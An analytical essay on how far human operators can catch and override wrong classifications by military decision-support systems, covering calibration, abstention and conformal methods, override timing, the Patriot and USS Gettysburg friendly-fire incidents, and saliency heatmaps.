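Some evidence can raise an analyst's confidence without changing the probability p. In September 2015, coalition airstrikes on family homes in Mosul killed four members of the Razzo family. Drones had watched for 95 minutes over three days and had seen unarmed men opening a gate for vehicles, which the coalition, in its report, took as a sign of "access control" by Islamic State. In *Ambiguity in the Conduct of Hostilities*, published by Just Security, the legal scholar Adil Haque objects that men opening a gate fit a civilian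 home equally well.

Systems that rate people by many weak clues can also produce many false alerts, even with a high threshold. Pollanen (2025), in *The Probabilistic Foundations of Surveillance Failure*, considers a system that checks 1,000 attributes, each of which an innocent person has a 0.5% chance of matching. The system flags anyone with at least 15 matches, three times the number expected by chance. In a city of one million innocent people, it produces about 226 false alerts. If only a handful of real targets live there, nearly every alert is wrong.

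A classifier's scores also carry over the mix of classes in its training data. Elkan derives a correction for a new base rate, which is easiest to read in terms of odds. If b was the share of hostile examples in training and b′ is their share in the area of operations, the corrected probability p′ satisfies

$$\frac{p'}{1-p'} = \frac{p}{1-p}\times\frac{b'/(1-b')}{b/(1-b)}$$

A score of 90% from a classifier trained on equal numbers of hostile and harmless ships becomes about 8% when corrected for waters where one ship in a hundred is hostile. The correction assumes that ships of each kind look as they did in training. HENSOLDT and Fraunhofer IOSB describe no such correction for their ship classifier. A warship isn't necessarily hostile, so even a correct "patrol boat" label is only part of the evidence for p.

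### Guarantees for declining to decide

Chow's rule is optimal only if the probabilities are exact, which *Abstaining Classification When Error Costs are Unequal and Unknown* (2018) calls impossible in practice. Newer methods provide only statistical guarantees that testers can check on data.

In selective classification, the system answers when its confidence exceeds a threshold and refers all other cases to a human. Its coverage is the share of cases it answers, and its selective risk is the error rate among those answers. As *ShiftGuard* (2026) explains, an algorithm by Geifman and El-Yaniv picks the threshold from labelled test cases, using a confidence interval to put an upper bound on the selective risk. If the threshold is fixed beforehand and the classifier answers for 300 test vessels without a mistake, testers can be 95% confident that its error rate on such vessels is below 1%.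 Showing that the rate is below 0.1% would take about 3,000 vessels without a mistake.

The bound applies to the average over all accepted cases, and it holds only if future cases come from the same distribution as the test cases. *Available Guardrails* (2026) measured the effect of a change in distribution, using requests to a digital assistant. When the share of requests outside the assistant's competence rose to 30%, the precision of its accepted answers fell to 75%. Exact reweighting brought precision back to 94%, but the assistant then answered fewer than half of the requests.

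The problem was worse when the requests looked the same but the right answers had changed. After a 5% change of this kind, newly labelled data restored precision only by roughly halving coverage, and after a 10% change the recalibrated system declined every request. Monitoring was also slow, and with 2,000 probes it detected a 2.5% change only 11% of the time. The naval equivalent would be an enemy who starts laying mines from ordinary fishing boats. No picture would look unusual, but the system's earlier certificate would no longer be valid.

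Conformal prediction returns a set of possible classes instead of a single label. Engineers first choose a tolerated error rate α, say 10%. For each of n labelled calibration cases they compute how badly the true class fits, for example as 1 minus its confidence score. They sort these n numbers and take the one in position (n+1)(1−α), rounded up, as the cutoff $\hat q$. For a new picture x, the set contains every class whose misfit is no greater than the cutoff:

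$$\Gamma(x) = \{\,k : 1 - p_k(x) \le \hat q\,\}, \qquad P\bigl(\text{true class} \in \Gamma(x)\bigr) \ge 1-\alpha$$

*Conformal Prediction Sets Improve Human Decision Making* (2024) stresses that the method works with any classifier and that the sets grow when the classifier is less certain. The guarantee holds only if new cases come from the same source as the calibration cases. With a cutoff of 0.85, a set contains every class that scores at least 15%, so the whaling ship's set would include both "training ship" and "patrol boat", which is a good reason to refer the case to a human. But a set, like a single label, can include only classes on the list.

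*A Deployment Audit of Release-Side Risk in Conformal Triage under Prevalence Shift* (2026) uses prediction sets to triage clinical cases. The system releases a case if its set contains only the harmless class, flags it if the set contains only the dangerous one, and sends it to a person if the set contains both or neither. The audit also separately counts the dangerous cases the system released. This count is essential because, where attackers are rare, software that always answers "civilian" has high coverage but misses every attacker.

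Engineers can prevent this by calibrating each class separately, but they need enough examples of every class, and the protection weakens when conditions change. *The Label Complexity of Useful Class-Conditional Prediction Sets under Distribution Shift* (2026) tested recordings of human actions with new people, camera angles and sensors. Average coverage fell, and coverage of the weakest class fell faster, almost to zero. *Does Marginal Coverage Guarantee Class-Conditional Safety for Zero-Shot VLMs Under Shift?* (2026) studied models that match pictures to text. Referring between 26% and 53% of the pictures brought average coverage back to about 90% but did little for the worst-served classes, some of which had no coverage.

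Learning to defer also takes the human into account. Engineers train the system on records of human decisions as well as on correct labels, so that it hands over the cases where a person is likely to do better. At best this minimises the expected error of human and machine together, for people and cases like those in the records. Armed forces have few records of engagements in which somebody later established the truth, and an officer in the twentieth hour of a watch may decide quite differently from the officers in the data. *READY or Not* (2026), which deals with AI agents in businesses, adds that a referral rate alone does not show what happens to the referred cases. It proposes testing the human review as part of the system.

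### How much error does referral remove?

On familiar data, referring a model's least confident cases to a human usually removes more errors than referring the same number at random. Lehmann and colleagues tested models on satellite and aerial images and measured how much accuracy improved when each model declined its least confident 10% of cases. As the simulated disturbance grew, the gain shrank to zero, and for the most overconfident models it became negative, so referring cases at random would have worked better.

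Better calibration may not improve the choice of which cases to refer to a human. *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?* (2025) found that temperature scaling improved calibration considerably but brought the classifier no closer to ideal referral. Ideal referral depends on ranking wrong answers below right ones, and temperature scaling mostly preserves the existing ranking. As the data moved away from the training conditions, for instance to cancer images from another hospital, the cases the system kept were no longer the easy ones.

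Average error can also hide the errors that matter most. *Not Just How Much, But Where* (2026) compared ten referral rules in a clinical test with 20% of cases referred, measuring the share of critical cases the machine missed among those it kept. With the rule designed to protect critical cases, the machine still missed 30% of them. With mutual information, a standard uncertainty measure, it missed 34%, even though that rule had referred more of the critical cases.

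Referrals become a greater burden when the system meets objects it has never seen. *Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues, 2021) separates ambiguity rejection, for inputs that fall between known classes, from novelty rejection, for inputs unlike the training data. Chow's rule handles only ambiguity. Novelty detectors have trouble telling a new type of ship from a new ship of a known type, as *Multi-Spectrogram Test-Time Adaptation for Open-Set Underwater Acoustic Target Recognition on Recording-Ordered Streams* (2026) found with underwater sound. The system rejected 30% of clips from vessels in its training data and 45% of clips from other vessels of the same types. With those other vessels, it distinguished known from unknown types little better than chance (an AUROC of 54%). A submarine crew in unfamiliar waters could expect many requests for help, mostly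 about ordinary ships.

### Would good thresholds make an override unnecessary?

Michael Santoro, a professor of management, argues in an essay for the Modern War Institute that last-minute human overrides are the least trustworthy way to correct an algorithm's errors. His example is a white van that may or may not carry explosives. He reasons that engineers can build the cues that guide a soldier's judgement into a model if those cues are systematic, and that otherwise the soldier is relying on intuition under stress. A situation too new for a model with extensive data is probably too new for one tired person. He wants doctrine and the rules of engagement to set the balance between missed threats and civilian deaths in advance, and operators to watch for systematic failure instead of second-guessing individual decisions.

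Much of Santoro's argument is right. A threshold of 0.9 would prevent an attack based on one score being slightly ahead, which is the mistake that worries HENSOLDT and Fraunhofer IOSB, and nobody would have to intervene. It is also fair to ask whether people under pressure override the right recommendations, though answering that requires evidence. But the argument is about an operator with "no more information than the system itself possesses", and that condition often fails. In the camp scenario of HENSOLDT and Fraunhofer IOSB, the officer hears radio traffic and talks to other soldiers, and the software has access to neither.

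Suppose the software gives a 95% probability that a truck is hostile, above the 90% threshold for firing. A patrol then reports by radio that it has just waved through a truck of that description carrying farm workers. Such a report is ten times as likely if the truck is civilian, so the odds that it is hostile fall from 19 to 1 to 1.9 to 1, a probability of 66%. That is below the threshold, so the force must hold fire. An officer who overrides the software's recommendation is applying the agreed policy to better information.

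*Applying Precautions in Target Verification with AI Decision Support Systems* (Wolf, 2025) distinguishes two kinds of human check. An operator can look at the software's data and ask whether the result seems right, or can apply a feature the software has not used. The value of the second kind depends on the feature. Checking only that a person is male, for example, can catch very few mistakes. According to a disputed report in +972 Magazine, the Israeli system Lavender rated most residents of Gaza from 1 to 100 as possible militants, and this was the only check before a name went on the target list.

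Thresholds also depend on scores that may be wrong, and better policy can't fix that. Chen and colleagues' classifier gave confidence scores of at least 90% for many aircraft of types it had not been trained on. Raising the threshold to 99% would stop some of those errors, but not the ones with the highest scores, and the system would also miss more real threats.

Costs fixed in advance can be wrong too. If a close-up shows thirty people on a deck where planners had assumed three, $C_a$ might rise from 9 to 90 and the threshold from 0.90 to 0.99. Engineers could let the software adjust the costs, as Elkan's bank does for the size of a payment, but only for circumstances that somebody foresaw and a sensor can measure. Shoker and Dorsey (2026), in *Testing the Limits*, also fear that turning complex assessments into numerical thresholds steers commanders towards the machine's choice. For example,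 an officer who sees "95%, threshold 90%" may stop checking how many people are on the deck.

### Who should set the costs

The values in the formula can come from the designers, the operators or the organisation that deploys the system, and *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation* (2018) warns that these groups may not agree on them. If designers and operators weigh the errors differently, they will disagree about what to do even when they agree on the probability.

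Wolf assigns the choice of threshold to the commander, whom the law obliges to do everything feasible to verify a target. The manufacturer should not make that choice, because it doesn't know the mission and is not accountable for the deaths. In Wolf's example, a strict profile is right 99% of the time but recognises only half of the real targets. If the commander accepts people who match 90% of the features, the system finds more of the targets but also wrongly selects more civilians. The commander has to quantify both effects, which is possible only if someone has first measured the false positive rate.

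Lawyers disagree about how much the required certainty may vary. Michael Schmitt, in Articles of War's *2023 DoD Manual Revision* (2023), holds that attackers may accept more uncertainty the more valuable the target is, rather than applying a single fixed threshold. His approach is close to the cost formula and has the same weakness, because a sufficiently valuable target could justify attacking someone who is probably a civilian. Haque, in his Just Security article, would prevent this by requiring at least a clear preponderance of reliable evidence in every case that the target is military, and more than that as the potential harm to civilians grows.

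Combining Haque's minimum with Santoro's demand for decisions in advance gives a workable division of labour. Political and military leaders, with legal advice, would set the minimum and the cost ratio for each mission in the rules of engagement. The commander on the spot could demand more certainty than the rules require, but could not accept less.

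## How an override works and how long it remains possible

Rules of engagement can set a sensible threshold in advance, but someone must still be able to stop a wrong decision before it takes effect. "Override" covers several acts, which are easiest to tell apart by what happens if the operator does nothing.

| Form | What the operator does | If the operator does nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Withholding consent | Refuses a request for approval, or leaves it unanswered | Nothing happens, and a real attack may succeed |
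| Vetoing | Stops an action the system is about to take | The system acts |
| Postponing | Delays a decision to gather more information | A request for approval stays open, but an automatic action starts on schedule |
| Acting first | Starts a countermeasure the system has not recommended | The system keeps watching |
| Aborting | Stops an action already under way, such as a missile in flight | The action runs to its end |
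| Deactivating | Switches the system off or takes it out of automatic mode | The system carries on, along with any errors it is making |

The US Army's Patriot air and missile defence system offers several of these forms. In *Patriot Wars*, Hawley (2017) describes its two modes, drawing on more than 35 years of experience with the system, much of it as an engineering psychologist for the Army. In semi-automatic mode, the human is in the loop, and Patriot fires only when an operator authorises it. In automatic mode, the human is on the loop, and Patriot fires unless an operator halts the engagement. An operator can still abort the missile in flight.

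A person can withhold consent by doing nothing, but every other form of override requires somebody to notice a problem and act on it.

A command to postpone firing works only if it stops the countdown. Suppose a system will fire in 30 seconds and the operator presses a button marked "wait". If the button silences the alarm but leaves the countdown running, the system will still fire when the 30 seconds are up.

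Acting before the software recommends it differs from other overrides because it usually adds force. HENSOLDT and Fraunhofer IOSB consider a user's ability to act when the software suggests waiting to be part of governability. This ability could save a camp from an attack its cameras can't see, but it also lets an officer open fire when the software recommends waiting. A military could reasonably require a second person to agree to this kind of override, but let anyone on watch order restraint.

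An operator can abort an attack only while the weapon can still respond to commands. The law of armed conflict requires attackers to cancel an attack once it becomes apparent that the target is not a military one, which is hard to do with a weapon that takes no commands after launch. Deactivating the software that recommended a strike does not recall a missile already launched or cancel an order that a gun crew has already received.

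### When advice needs an override

An override is necessary only when advice takes effect without further human action. In the camp-protection scenario, the officer must act on the software's recommendation that the local police escort the children out of the security perimeter. If the officer ignores it, no police come and nobody has to cancel anything.

In the scenario, that happens when the software puts the guards on standby. Whether this step is harmless depends on the guards' orders. Suppose guards on standby may fire at any vehicle that crosses the inner perimeter, while guards on normal duty must ask first. Putting them on standby would then remove a later human decision, and an officer who saw only the word "standby" would have no reason to intervene. HENSOLDT and Fraunhofer IOSB describe no such orders, but a similar hidden link between readiness and firing led to a pilot's death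 in a 2003 incident involving a Patriot unit.

The officer in the camp can also wait when the software already recommends a strong measure against the armed truck, or act before the software recommends it. For example, a scout might report by radio that men are loading weapons onto the truck while it is still a speck in the airborne camera's image. The software has no access to the radio, so it would continue to request more information while the officer called out the guards.

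If the officer does nothing, the guards stay on standby and the truck keeps coming. The alerts become more urgent as the time to react shrinks, but the software does not trigger the stronger countermeasures itself. This default protects the children from a mistaken response but leaves the camp exposed if the officer is overwhelmed.

The officer also has to click to acknowledge each update, and the software logs the click. This record is useful for a later inquiry, as long as acknowledging an update and approving a strike have separate buttons. If one button did both, an officer clearing a backlog of notices could approve a strike by accident.

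The third scenario in HENSOLDT and Fraunhofer IOSB's paper is set in a divided city and comes closer to an attack. A chat assistant reports that a hostile convoy has passed certain coordinates and is now a valid target. The operator verifies this and approves the target. The chat icon then turns grey to show that the matter is resolved, and the operator can archive the conversation.

Before any weapon arrives, however, an ambulance could join the convoy, or the vehicles could turn into a residential street. The operator would then need to withdraw the approval, but the scenario includes no way to do so. Meanwhile, the interface has moved the operator's attention to another vehicle. A design that promises an override "at any point" should keep an approved attack on the screen until it can no longer be stopped.

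### The time budget

The point of no return is the moment after which no human command can prevent the effect. If time runs from the moment the system produces a wrong result, the operator's spare time is

$$t_{\text{spare}} = t_{\text{no return}} - (t_{\text{display}} + t_{\text{notice}} + t_{\text{understand}} + t_{\text{decide}} + t_{\text{transmit}})$$

If the answer is negative, the operator has an override button but cannot use it in time.

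In two invented examples, a ship's defence system fires unless somebody vetoes it. In the slow example, the system mistakes a fishing boat for an attacker. The boat is 12 kilometres away, approaches at 10 metres a second (about 20 knots), and will come under fire at 3 kilometres. It will take 900 seconds to travel the 9 kilometres to that point. In the fast example, the system mistakes a friendly jet for a missile. The jet is 24 kilometres away, approaches at 300 metres a second, and will come under fire at 12 kilometres, in 40 seconds.

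| Step | Fishing boat | Friendly jet |
|---|---|---|
| Time until the system fires | 900 s | 40 s |
| Display the result | 5 s | 2 s |
| Notice it | 60 s | 5 s |
| Understand that it is wrong | 180 s | 15 s |
| Decide to stop | 120 s | 10 s |
| Transmit the command | 15 s | 3 s |
| Time to spare | 520 s | 5 s |

With the boat, the officer can look away for a minute, study the picture, call the boat by radio and consult the captain, and still have more than eight minutes left. With the jet, the officer has no time to consult anybody, because a question to headquarters that took 10 seconds to answer would take twice the spare time.

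An average margin of five seconds can still leave many overrides too late. If the operator's total time is normally distributed with a mean of 35 seconds and a standard deviation of 10, it will exceed the 40 seconds available 31% of the time, and the system would shoot down nearly one friendly jet in three.

One remedy is to fire later. If the system waits until the jet is 9 kilometres away, the operator gains 10 seconds and misses the deadline only 7% of the time. But against a real missile, the ship has 10 seconds less to fire again if its first shot misses.

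Another remedy is a weapon that accepts an abort command after launch. Suppose the ship's interceptor flies at 900 metres a second. It and the jet close the 12 kilometres between them at 1,200 metres a second, so they meet after 10 seconds. If the interceptor accepts an abort until two seconds before impact, the deadline for an override moves from 40 seconds to 48. An operator who needs 45 seconds is too late to veto the launch but can still abort the interceptor before it hits the jet.

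When the system needs an operator's consent to engage a target, the target gets through if the operator runs out of time. The enemy's speed sets that deadline, and designers cannot extend it by changing the software.

The time an operator needs to understand the situation is the hardest part of the time budget to predict, because the operator may have to wait for evidence. If the jet's identification radio is broken and it is flying straight at the ship, even a quick and careful officer may find nothing wrong with the system's assessment until the jet turns. Fifteen seconds is enough only if evidence of the error appears in that time.

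### Lost communications and safe defaults

When the link between the operator and the weapon fails, for example because of jamming, the operator's commands cannot get through. A weapon that needs the operator's approval then stays idle, but one that fires unless the operator vetoes it will fire.

Engineers therefore have to choose a default, which is what the weapon does when it receives no message. It might hold fire, complete only the engagement a person has already approved, or carry on as before. Engineers can also make an operator's authorisation expire after, say, 30 seconds unless the operator renews it, which turns a veto system into a consent system whenever the link goes down. But an enemy who can jam the link can then disarm the weapon.

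No default is safe for everyone. Holding fire protects anyone the system has misidentified but endangers anyone a real missile is approaching. Setting a different default for each kind of target makes the default depend on the system's classification. If the rule is to hold fire on aircraft but shoot at ballistic missiles, which arrive too fast for discussion, the default will be to shoot at any aircraft the system mistakes for a ballistic missile.

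A failed link can also keep operators from receiving a report from another unit that would have led them to override, even if the override button still works. This happened to the Patriot crew that shot down a British aircraft in March 2003.

### The British Tornado

The friendly-fire incidents involving Patriot in 2003 and the combat system of USS Gettysburg in 2024 are good evidence of how crews respond to a wrong classification when they have very little time. Both systems were automated, with people making decisions, and neither relied on modern machine learning. Patriot, for example, classified objects with criteria that people had programmed into it. The incidents therefore can't be used to estimate how often a neural network misidentifies aircraft.

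Patriot's automatic mode came from Safeguard, a 1970s US system for stopping nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Hawley explains that Patriot works lower down, where the sky is more crowded and mistakes are more likely, and that its rules are "brittle", meaning unreliable in unusual or ambiguous situations. The Army at first told crews not to use automatic mode, but reversed this in the 1991 Gulf War because engagements with ballistic missiles were too fast and complex for operators to direct. The mode was also mostly all or nothing, with few points at which an operator could influence an engagement.

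On the night of 22 March 2003, a Royal Air Force Tornado returning from Iraq was beginning its descent to its base in Kuwait when a Patriot battery watching for Iraqi ballistic missiles detected it. According to the UK Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004), the symbol on the Patriot crew's radar screen indicated an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars, coming directly at them. The battery sent an IFF query, the radio challenge that friendly aircraft answer automatically, and got no response. The crew launched a missile, which killed the Tornado's pilot and navigator instantly.

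The classification was wrong because the criteria were too broad. They covered the many anti-radiation missiles available worldwide, and a descending Tornado met them. The RAF's board of inquiry thought the criteria should have been much tighter and based on the weapons Iraq was known to have.

Two further safeguards failed. The Tornado's IFF equipment had a fault, most likely a power failure that the cockpit instruments did not show. The battery had not loaded the codes for a second, unencrypted IFF mode that all coalition aircraft used. The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so its crew could reach battalion headquarters only through a radio relay at a neighbouring battery. The board thought a better picture of the airspace would probably have helped the battery's crew recognise a friendly aircraft that had no working IFF.

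The crew had about one minute to decide whether to engage. The Cove's article on the incident gives three minutes from classification to destruction, but that includes the missile's flight.

The crew could have prevented the launch in either operating mode, by withholding consent if the weapon required it or by halting the engagement if it fired automatically. The Ministry of Defence does not say which mode the battery was in, but its description of a crew that decided and launched suggests that the weapon needed their consent. The Defense Science Board (2005), a Pentagon advisory body, however, described Patriot's operating protocol in the war as "largely automatic".

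The RAF board found that if the crew had delayed firing, the system would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed. The crew could have delayed without discovering the error or understanding the classification criteria.

But waiting looked more dangerous than firing to the crew, who believed that a missile was heading for them. Their training had taught them to react quickly, engage early and trust the system, and had not focused on identifying false alarms. *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004) reports that US Central Command concluded that the crew had fired in "perceived self-defense" and followed existing procedures and rules of engagement. Because the rules allowed the shot, an override would have required the crew to be more cautious than their orders required while they thought their lives were at risk.

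The people who wrote those orders had more time to weigh the odds. Over 30 days, coalition aircraft flew some 41,000 sorties, while Patriot engaged nine enemy ballistic missiles. The Defense Science Board put the ratio of friendly to enemy objects at 4,000 to 1. It estimated that the 60 or so Patriot units deployed could have observed friendly aircraft millions of times, so even a very rare failure was likely to kill somebody. This was a strong reason to require more evidence before firing at something that might be an aircraft.

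The Tornado's two-man crew had no override. Procedures existed for flying with a failed IFF, but the crew could use them only if they knew that theirs had failed. The head of RAF Strike Command later recommended an IFF check with a control authority after every take-off, and a cockpit warning triggered by every type of failure.

### The US Navy F/A-18

After the Tornado's loss, commanders wanted a "second look" before Patriot fired again, so they had the batteries put their launchers on standby. The system could stay in automatic mode, but it could not fire until somebody returned a launcher to ready. This was a sensible default because Patriot would not shoot anything down if the crew did nothing.

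Electromagnetic interference then produced a false track, which the system reported as a ballistic missile. Hawley recounts that the tactical director, an officer at battalion level, gave the order "Bring your launchers to ready." The officer meant to prepare for an engagement, but the batteries were in automatic mode against ballistic missiles, so the first available launcher fired as soon as it was ready. The officer either did not know this would happen or forgot under pressure.

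There was no ballistic missile. As the interceptor approached the place where one should have been, it switched on its own seeker and found a US Navy F/A-18. It destroyed the aircraft and killed the pilot, Nathan White.

Because the batteries were in automatic mode, the order to make the launchers ready was in effect an order to fire. Taking the launchers off standby was the only remaining step that needed human consent, and the tactical director gave that consent without realising it. The officer could have prevented the shot by leaving the launchers on standby, or by having the batteries leave automatic mode before making the launchers ready. Since the track was false, neither choice would have done any harm. A better design would have required a separate command to fire.

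A third override, terminating the engagement while the missile was in flight, remained possible after launch. An Army board of inquiry judged that there had been enough evidence during the flight to do this, and it recommended a formal reprimand for the tactical director for not doing so. Hawley calls this judgment hindsight bias and considers the reprimand unwarranted. In his view, the crews did what their training and commanders had taught them, and they never knew for certain that they had engaged the F/A-18.

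Hawley's argument seems stronger. To abort the missile, the officer would have had to realise that it was in the air because of the order, doubt the track, and send the command, all within the missile's flight time. Even if the evidence was on the screen, there was very little time to notice and understand it. Thomas Ricks reported in a December 2004 article, reproduced by the AI Incident Database, that the official investigation blamed operators at two Patriot batteries. The pilot's father, a former combat pilot, told Ricks that he did not hold them responsible.

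*Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* (Hawley, 2007) reports that the two shootdowns made up 18% of the 11 Patriot engagements by US units in that war. Earlier operational tests had already shown that Patriot could misclassify what it tracked, but training and procedures did not reflect this. Hawley partly blames automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine's advice when it is wrong. The Army's board concluded that crews with such limited training should not operate such a deadly system.

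The automatic mode also has advantages. Patriot engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened the areas it was defending. The Defense Science Board rated eight of those engagements successes and the ninth a probable success. Hawley accepts that operators who had to approve every shot could fall behind in a heavy missile attack.

A very cautious default can prevent a weapon from being used when it is needed. After the F/A-18's loss, the Air Force barred Patriot units from firing, even in self-defence, without specific approval from its own controllers. Hawley writes that there is often too little time to get such approval for a shot at a ballistic missile, so the decision in effect took Patriot out of the war. Nobody was harmed as a result, because Iraq fired no more ballistic missiles that Patriot needed to stop.

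The Defense Science Board recommended giving operators more oversight and control, with new software, displays and training to support it. Hawley is less optimistic about what people can do with that control. US policy had long required "positive human control" over these weapons, but no one had clearly defined it, and he thinks that in practice it sometimes meant little more than having somebody at the console. An Army general described the job to him as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". Both use up the time budget, because bored operators take longer to notice a problem and then, if they panic, longer to understand it.

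The Army added checks on engagement decisions and taught crews to question the system's classifications. But Hawley reported in 2017 that similar mistakes still occurred in operational tests, particularly when a test departed from its script.

### USS Gettysburg

In December 2024, the cruiser USS Gettysburg was in charge of air defence for the carrier USS Harry S. Truman and its escorts in the Red Sea. Houthi forces in Yemen were attacking the group with drones and missiles. The cruiser used Aegis, an automated system that tracks aircraft and ships and controls the ship's weapons. USS Vincennes, which shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988, carried an earlier version. The Navy's investigation treated the shots in the 2024 incident as the captain's decision, and Aegis did not fire on its own.

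The cruiser's crew mistook two F/A-18F Super Hornets coming in to land on the carrier for anti-ship cruise missiles. The ship fired one missile at each between 11:25 and 11:26 p.m. GMT on 21 December (22 December in the Red Sea), according to Air Force Times' report on the investigation.

The crew of the first jet saw the launch and assumed the ship was aiming at a drone. When the missile changed course towards them, they ejected, and it destroyed their aircraft. The second crew switched on their afterburners and kept a hand on the ejection handle. The second missile's motor burned out, and the missile passed one or two aircraft lengths behind them. The ship also targeted a third Super Hornet but did not fire at it.

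The misidentification had many causes. Link 16, the data network through which ships and aircraft share their positions, had been down for about three hours that evening. The ship's IFF equipment had failed repeatedly, and the sailors on watch did not know it was not working. According to TWZ's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet*, the cruiser had also reduced its radar coverage until shortly before the shots so that a helicopter could land, and the radar aircraft overhead was also having problems. Observers on the cruiser believed all friendly aircraft had already landed.

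The ship's crew had little experience with the rest of the group to help them fill the gaps. The Gettysburg had spent only seven of the previous 45 days with the group and had taken no part in planning that day's strikes on Yemen. When commanders reassigned some of the strike aircraft to defend the ships, the captain was surprised enough to raise concerns with his superiors.

At 11:25, the strike group's legal officer saw friendly tracks where the display had shown an enemy missile, which was the first sign of the error outside the cruiser. Then somebody called over a voice circuit, "Stop shooting at us." Word of possible friendly fire spread, but investigators found that the battle watch captain, an officer overseeing the fight, did not cancel the engagement or order anyone to hold or cease fire for almost five minutes.

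The captain could have overridden the decision to engage the first jet by withholding permission to fire. Investigators concluded that his decision was wrong given all the information available to him, though they also found that he had lost track of the situation and that his team could not help him regain it. Task & Purpose's *Navy cruiser mistook fighter jets for incoming missiles during chaotic night* (2025) reports that the investigators judged that people across the group had "sufficient information and the time required to prevent the incident".

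U.S. Fleet Forces Command's *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (2025) lists a lack of "forceful backup" aboard the cruiser among the causes. Forceful backup, in which sailors who see a mistake speak up firmly and if necessary contradict a superior, is a kind of override that no software provides. Sailors can use it only if they know something the captain does not, and many of them shared his false picture because IFF was silently failing.

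The second jet is the harder case because the cruiser engaged it about a minute after the first, when there was already direct evidence that something had gone wrong. The warning had to get from the voice circuit to somebody who understood it, then to somebody with authority over the cruiser, and then to the captain. TWZ reports that people on the cruiser ignored calls to cease fire or did not hear them. The pilots knew the classification was wrong, but they could not stop the missile themselves and depended on others to pass on their call.

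Air Force Times writes that it was already too late to avert disaster by the time commanders saw it coming. That is fair for the first jet, but investigators found that the admiral in charge of the strike group should have stepped in and stopped the shot at the second, according to Task & Purpose. A minute is enough to stop a shot only if nobody has to deliberate. The Navy already has a code word for possible friendly fire, "Bittersweet". If every ship had to stop shooting when it heard the word and investigate afterwards, understanding and deciding would take almost no time. But a mistaken call during a real missile attack would leave the ships undefended until it was sorted out.

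Both missiles had left the ship within the first minute or so of the five minutes of silence, so an order in the fourth minute would have helped neither crew. It would still have protected the third jet if the cruiser had decided to fire at it. The delay is evidence of how slowly an order to stop can travel, even when the people who should give it have been told that their own side is under fire.

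The Navy relieved the captain in January 2025. TWZ reports that by the time the Navy published the investigation that December, it had spent more than $55 million correcting faults in Aegis, including an IFF software problem that affected cruisers and other ships. It also started 15 training initiatives. A working IFF would have shown the crew that the two jets were friendly before the captain had to decide whether to fire, when holding fire was all an override required.

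## What the operator must see to recognise a wrong classification

To use an override well, an operator needs some evidence that a classification is wrong. Most operators never see the target directly, so that evidence usually has to come from a display. The captain of USS Gettysburg could have withheld permission to fire, but the equipment that would have given him a reason to do so had failed without the watch noticing.

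### The submarine display

HENSOLDT and Fraunhofer IOSB designed their submarine display to supply such evidence when the classifier is unsure. The officer meets it in this order:

| What appears on the screen | What the officer learns about the vessel |
|---|---|
| A red box and a low-confidence warning | Only that the software can't classify it |
| The scores for both labels, as graphics | Two candidate types, both of them wrong |
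| The consequences of each error: harm to the submarine or harm to civilians | Nothing, but the officer learns how careful to be |
| A heatmap for each label | Which parts of the picture raised each score |
| An enlarged view of the bow | The object there is a whaling harpoon |

The heatmaps open when the officer clicks a button marked "analyse", and the software logs the click.

The officer could identify the ship only from the enlarged view. The heatmap drew the officer's attention to the bow, but a deck gun in the same place could have produced the same heatmap. The officer still had to look at the object and know what a whaling harpoon looks like. HENSOLDT and Fraunhofer IOSB credit the heatmaps with exposing the classifier's "erroneous reliance on the harpoon", but someone had to recognise the harpoon before anyone could call that reliance erroneous.

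The heatmap may well have saved time, since an officer without it might have searched the whole ship. Researchers could test this by giving one group of officers the zoom alone and another group the zoom and the heatmap, then comparing how many identify the ship and how quickly. A plain instruction to inspect the bow of every unidentified vessel might work as well as the heatmap.

The zoom is also limited because it is digital. It only enlarges pixels that the camera has already recorded, so a harpoon three pixels wide would remain a smudge. The sequence starts with the warning, which would not appear if the system misclassified an object with high confidence.

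### How RISE makes a heatmap

Petsiuk, Das and Saenko (2018), in *RISE*, introduced the method behind the white paper's heatmaps. It needs no access to the inside of the classifier. It hides parts of the picture at random, many times over, and records how the score changes:

1. Draw a coarse grid, 7 by 7 cells in the original tests, and switch each cell on or off at random.
2. Enlarge the grid to the size of the picture with soft edges, and shift it by a random amount. The result is a mask.
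3. Darken the picture wherever the mask is off, run the classifier on what remains, and record the score for the chosen class.
4. Repeat this with thousands of masks. Petsiuk and colleagues used 4,000 for one network and 8,000 for another.
5. Average the masks, giving more weight to those that left a high score.

In symbols, let $s_i$ be the score the classifier gives the picture under the i-th of N masks, and let $m_i(\lambda)$ be how visible that mask leaves pixel λ, from 0 (hidden) to 1 (fully visible). The importance of the pixel is then

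$$S(\lambda) \approx \frac{s_1 m_1(\lambda) + s_2 m_2(\lambda) + \dots + s_N m_N(\lambda)}{N\,\bar{m}}$$

Here $\bar{m}$ is the average value of a mask at a pixel, which is 0.5 if half the cells are on. The result is roughly the average score when that pixel is visible.

An invented example with only two regions and four masks shows the arithmetic:

| Bow | Rigging | Score for "patrol boat" |
|---|---|---|
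| Visible | Visible | 20% |
| Visible | Hidden | 24% |
| Hidden | Visible | 6% |
| Hidden | Hidden | 2% |

The bow's importance is the average of 20% and 24%, or 22%. The rigging's importance is the average of 20% and 6%, or 13%, which is also the average over all four masks. The bow therefore appears hot in the first heatmap and the rigging doesn't. Repeating the calculation with the scores for "training ship" gives the second heatmap.

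The masks are coarse because, if the method hid pixels one by one, slight changes could make the score jump erratically, and averaging this out would take far more masks. Even so, Petsiuk and colleagues report that some maps are noisy and that the method needs a lot of computing. A computer that runs the classifier 1,000 times a second would need eight seconds for 8,000 masks. That delay is acceptable for a distant fishing boat, but it would use up more than half of the 15 seconds allowed for understanding in the earlier example of the friendly jet.

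*Grad-CAM* (2016) introduced an alternative that avoids the thousands of runs by using the network's internal values. The method, also called Grad-CAM, takes the last layer that still records where in the picture each pattern occurs and calculates how strongly the class score responds to each pattern. It then adds up the patterns, weighted by those responses, to produce a coarse map of the areas that supported the classification. A navy that buys a sealed product may not have access to the internal values.

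### What a heatmap leaves open

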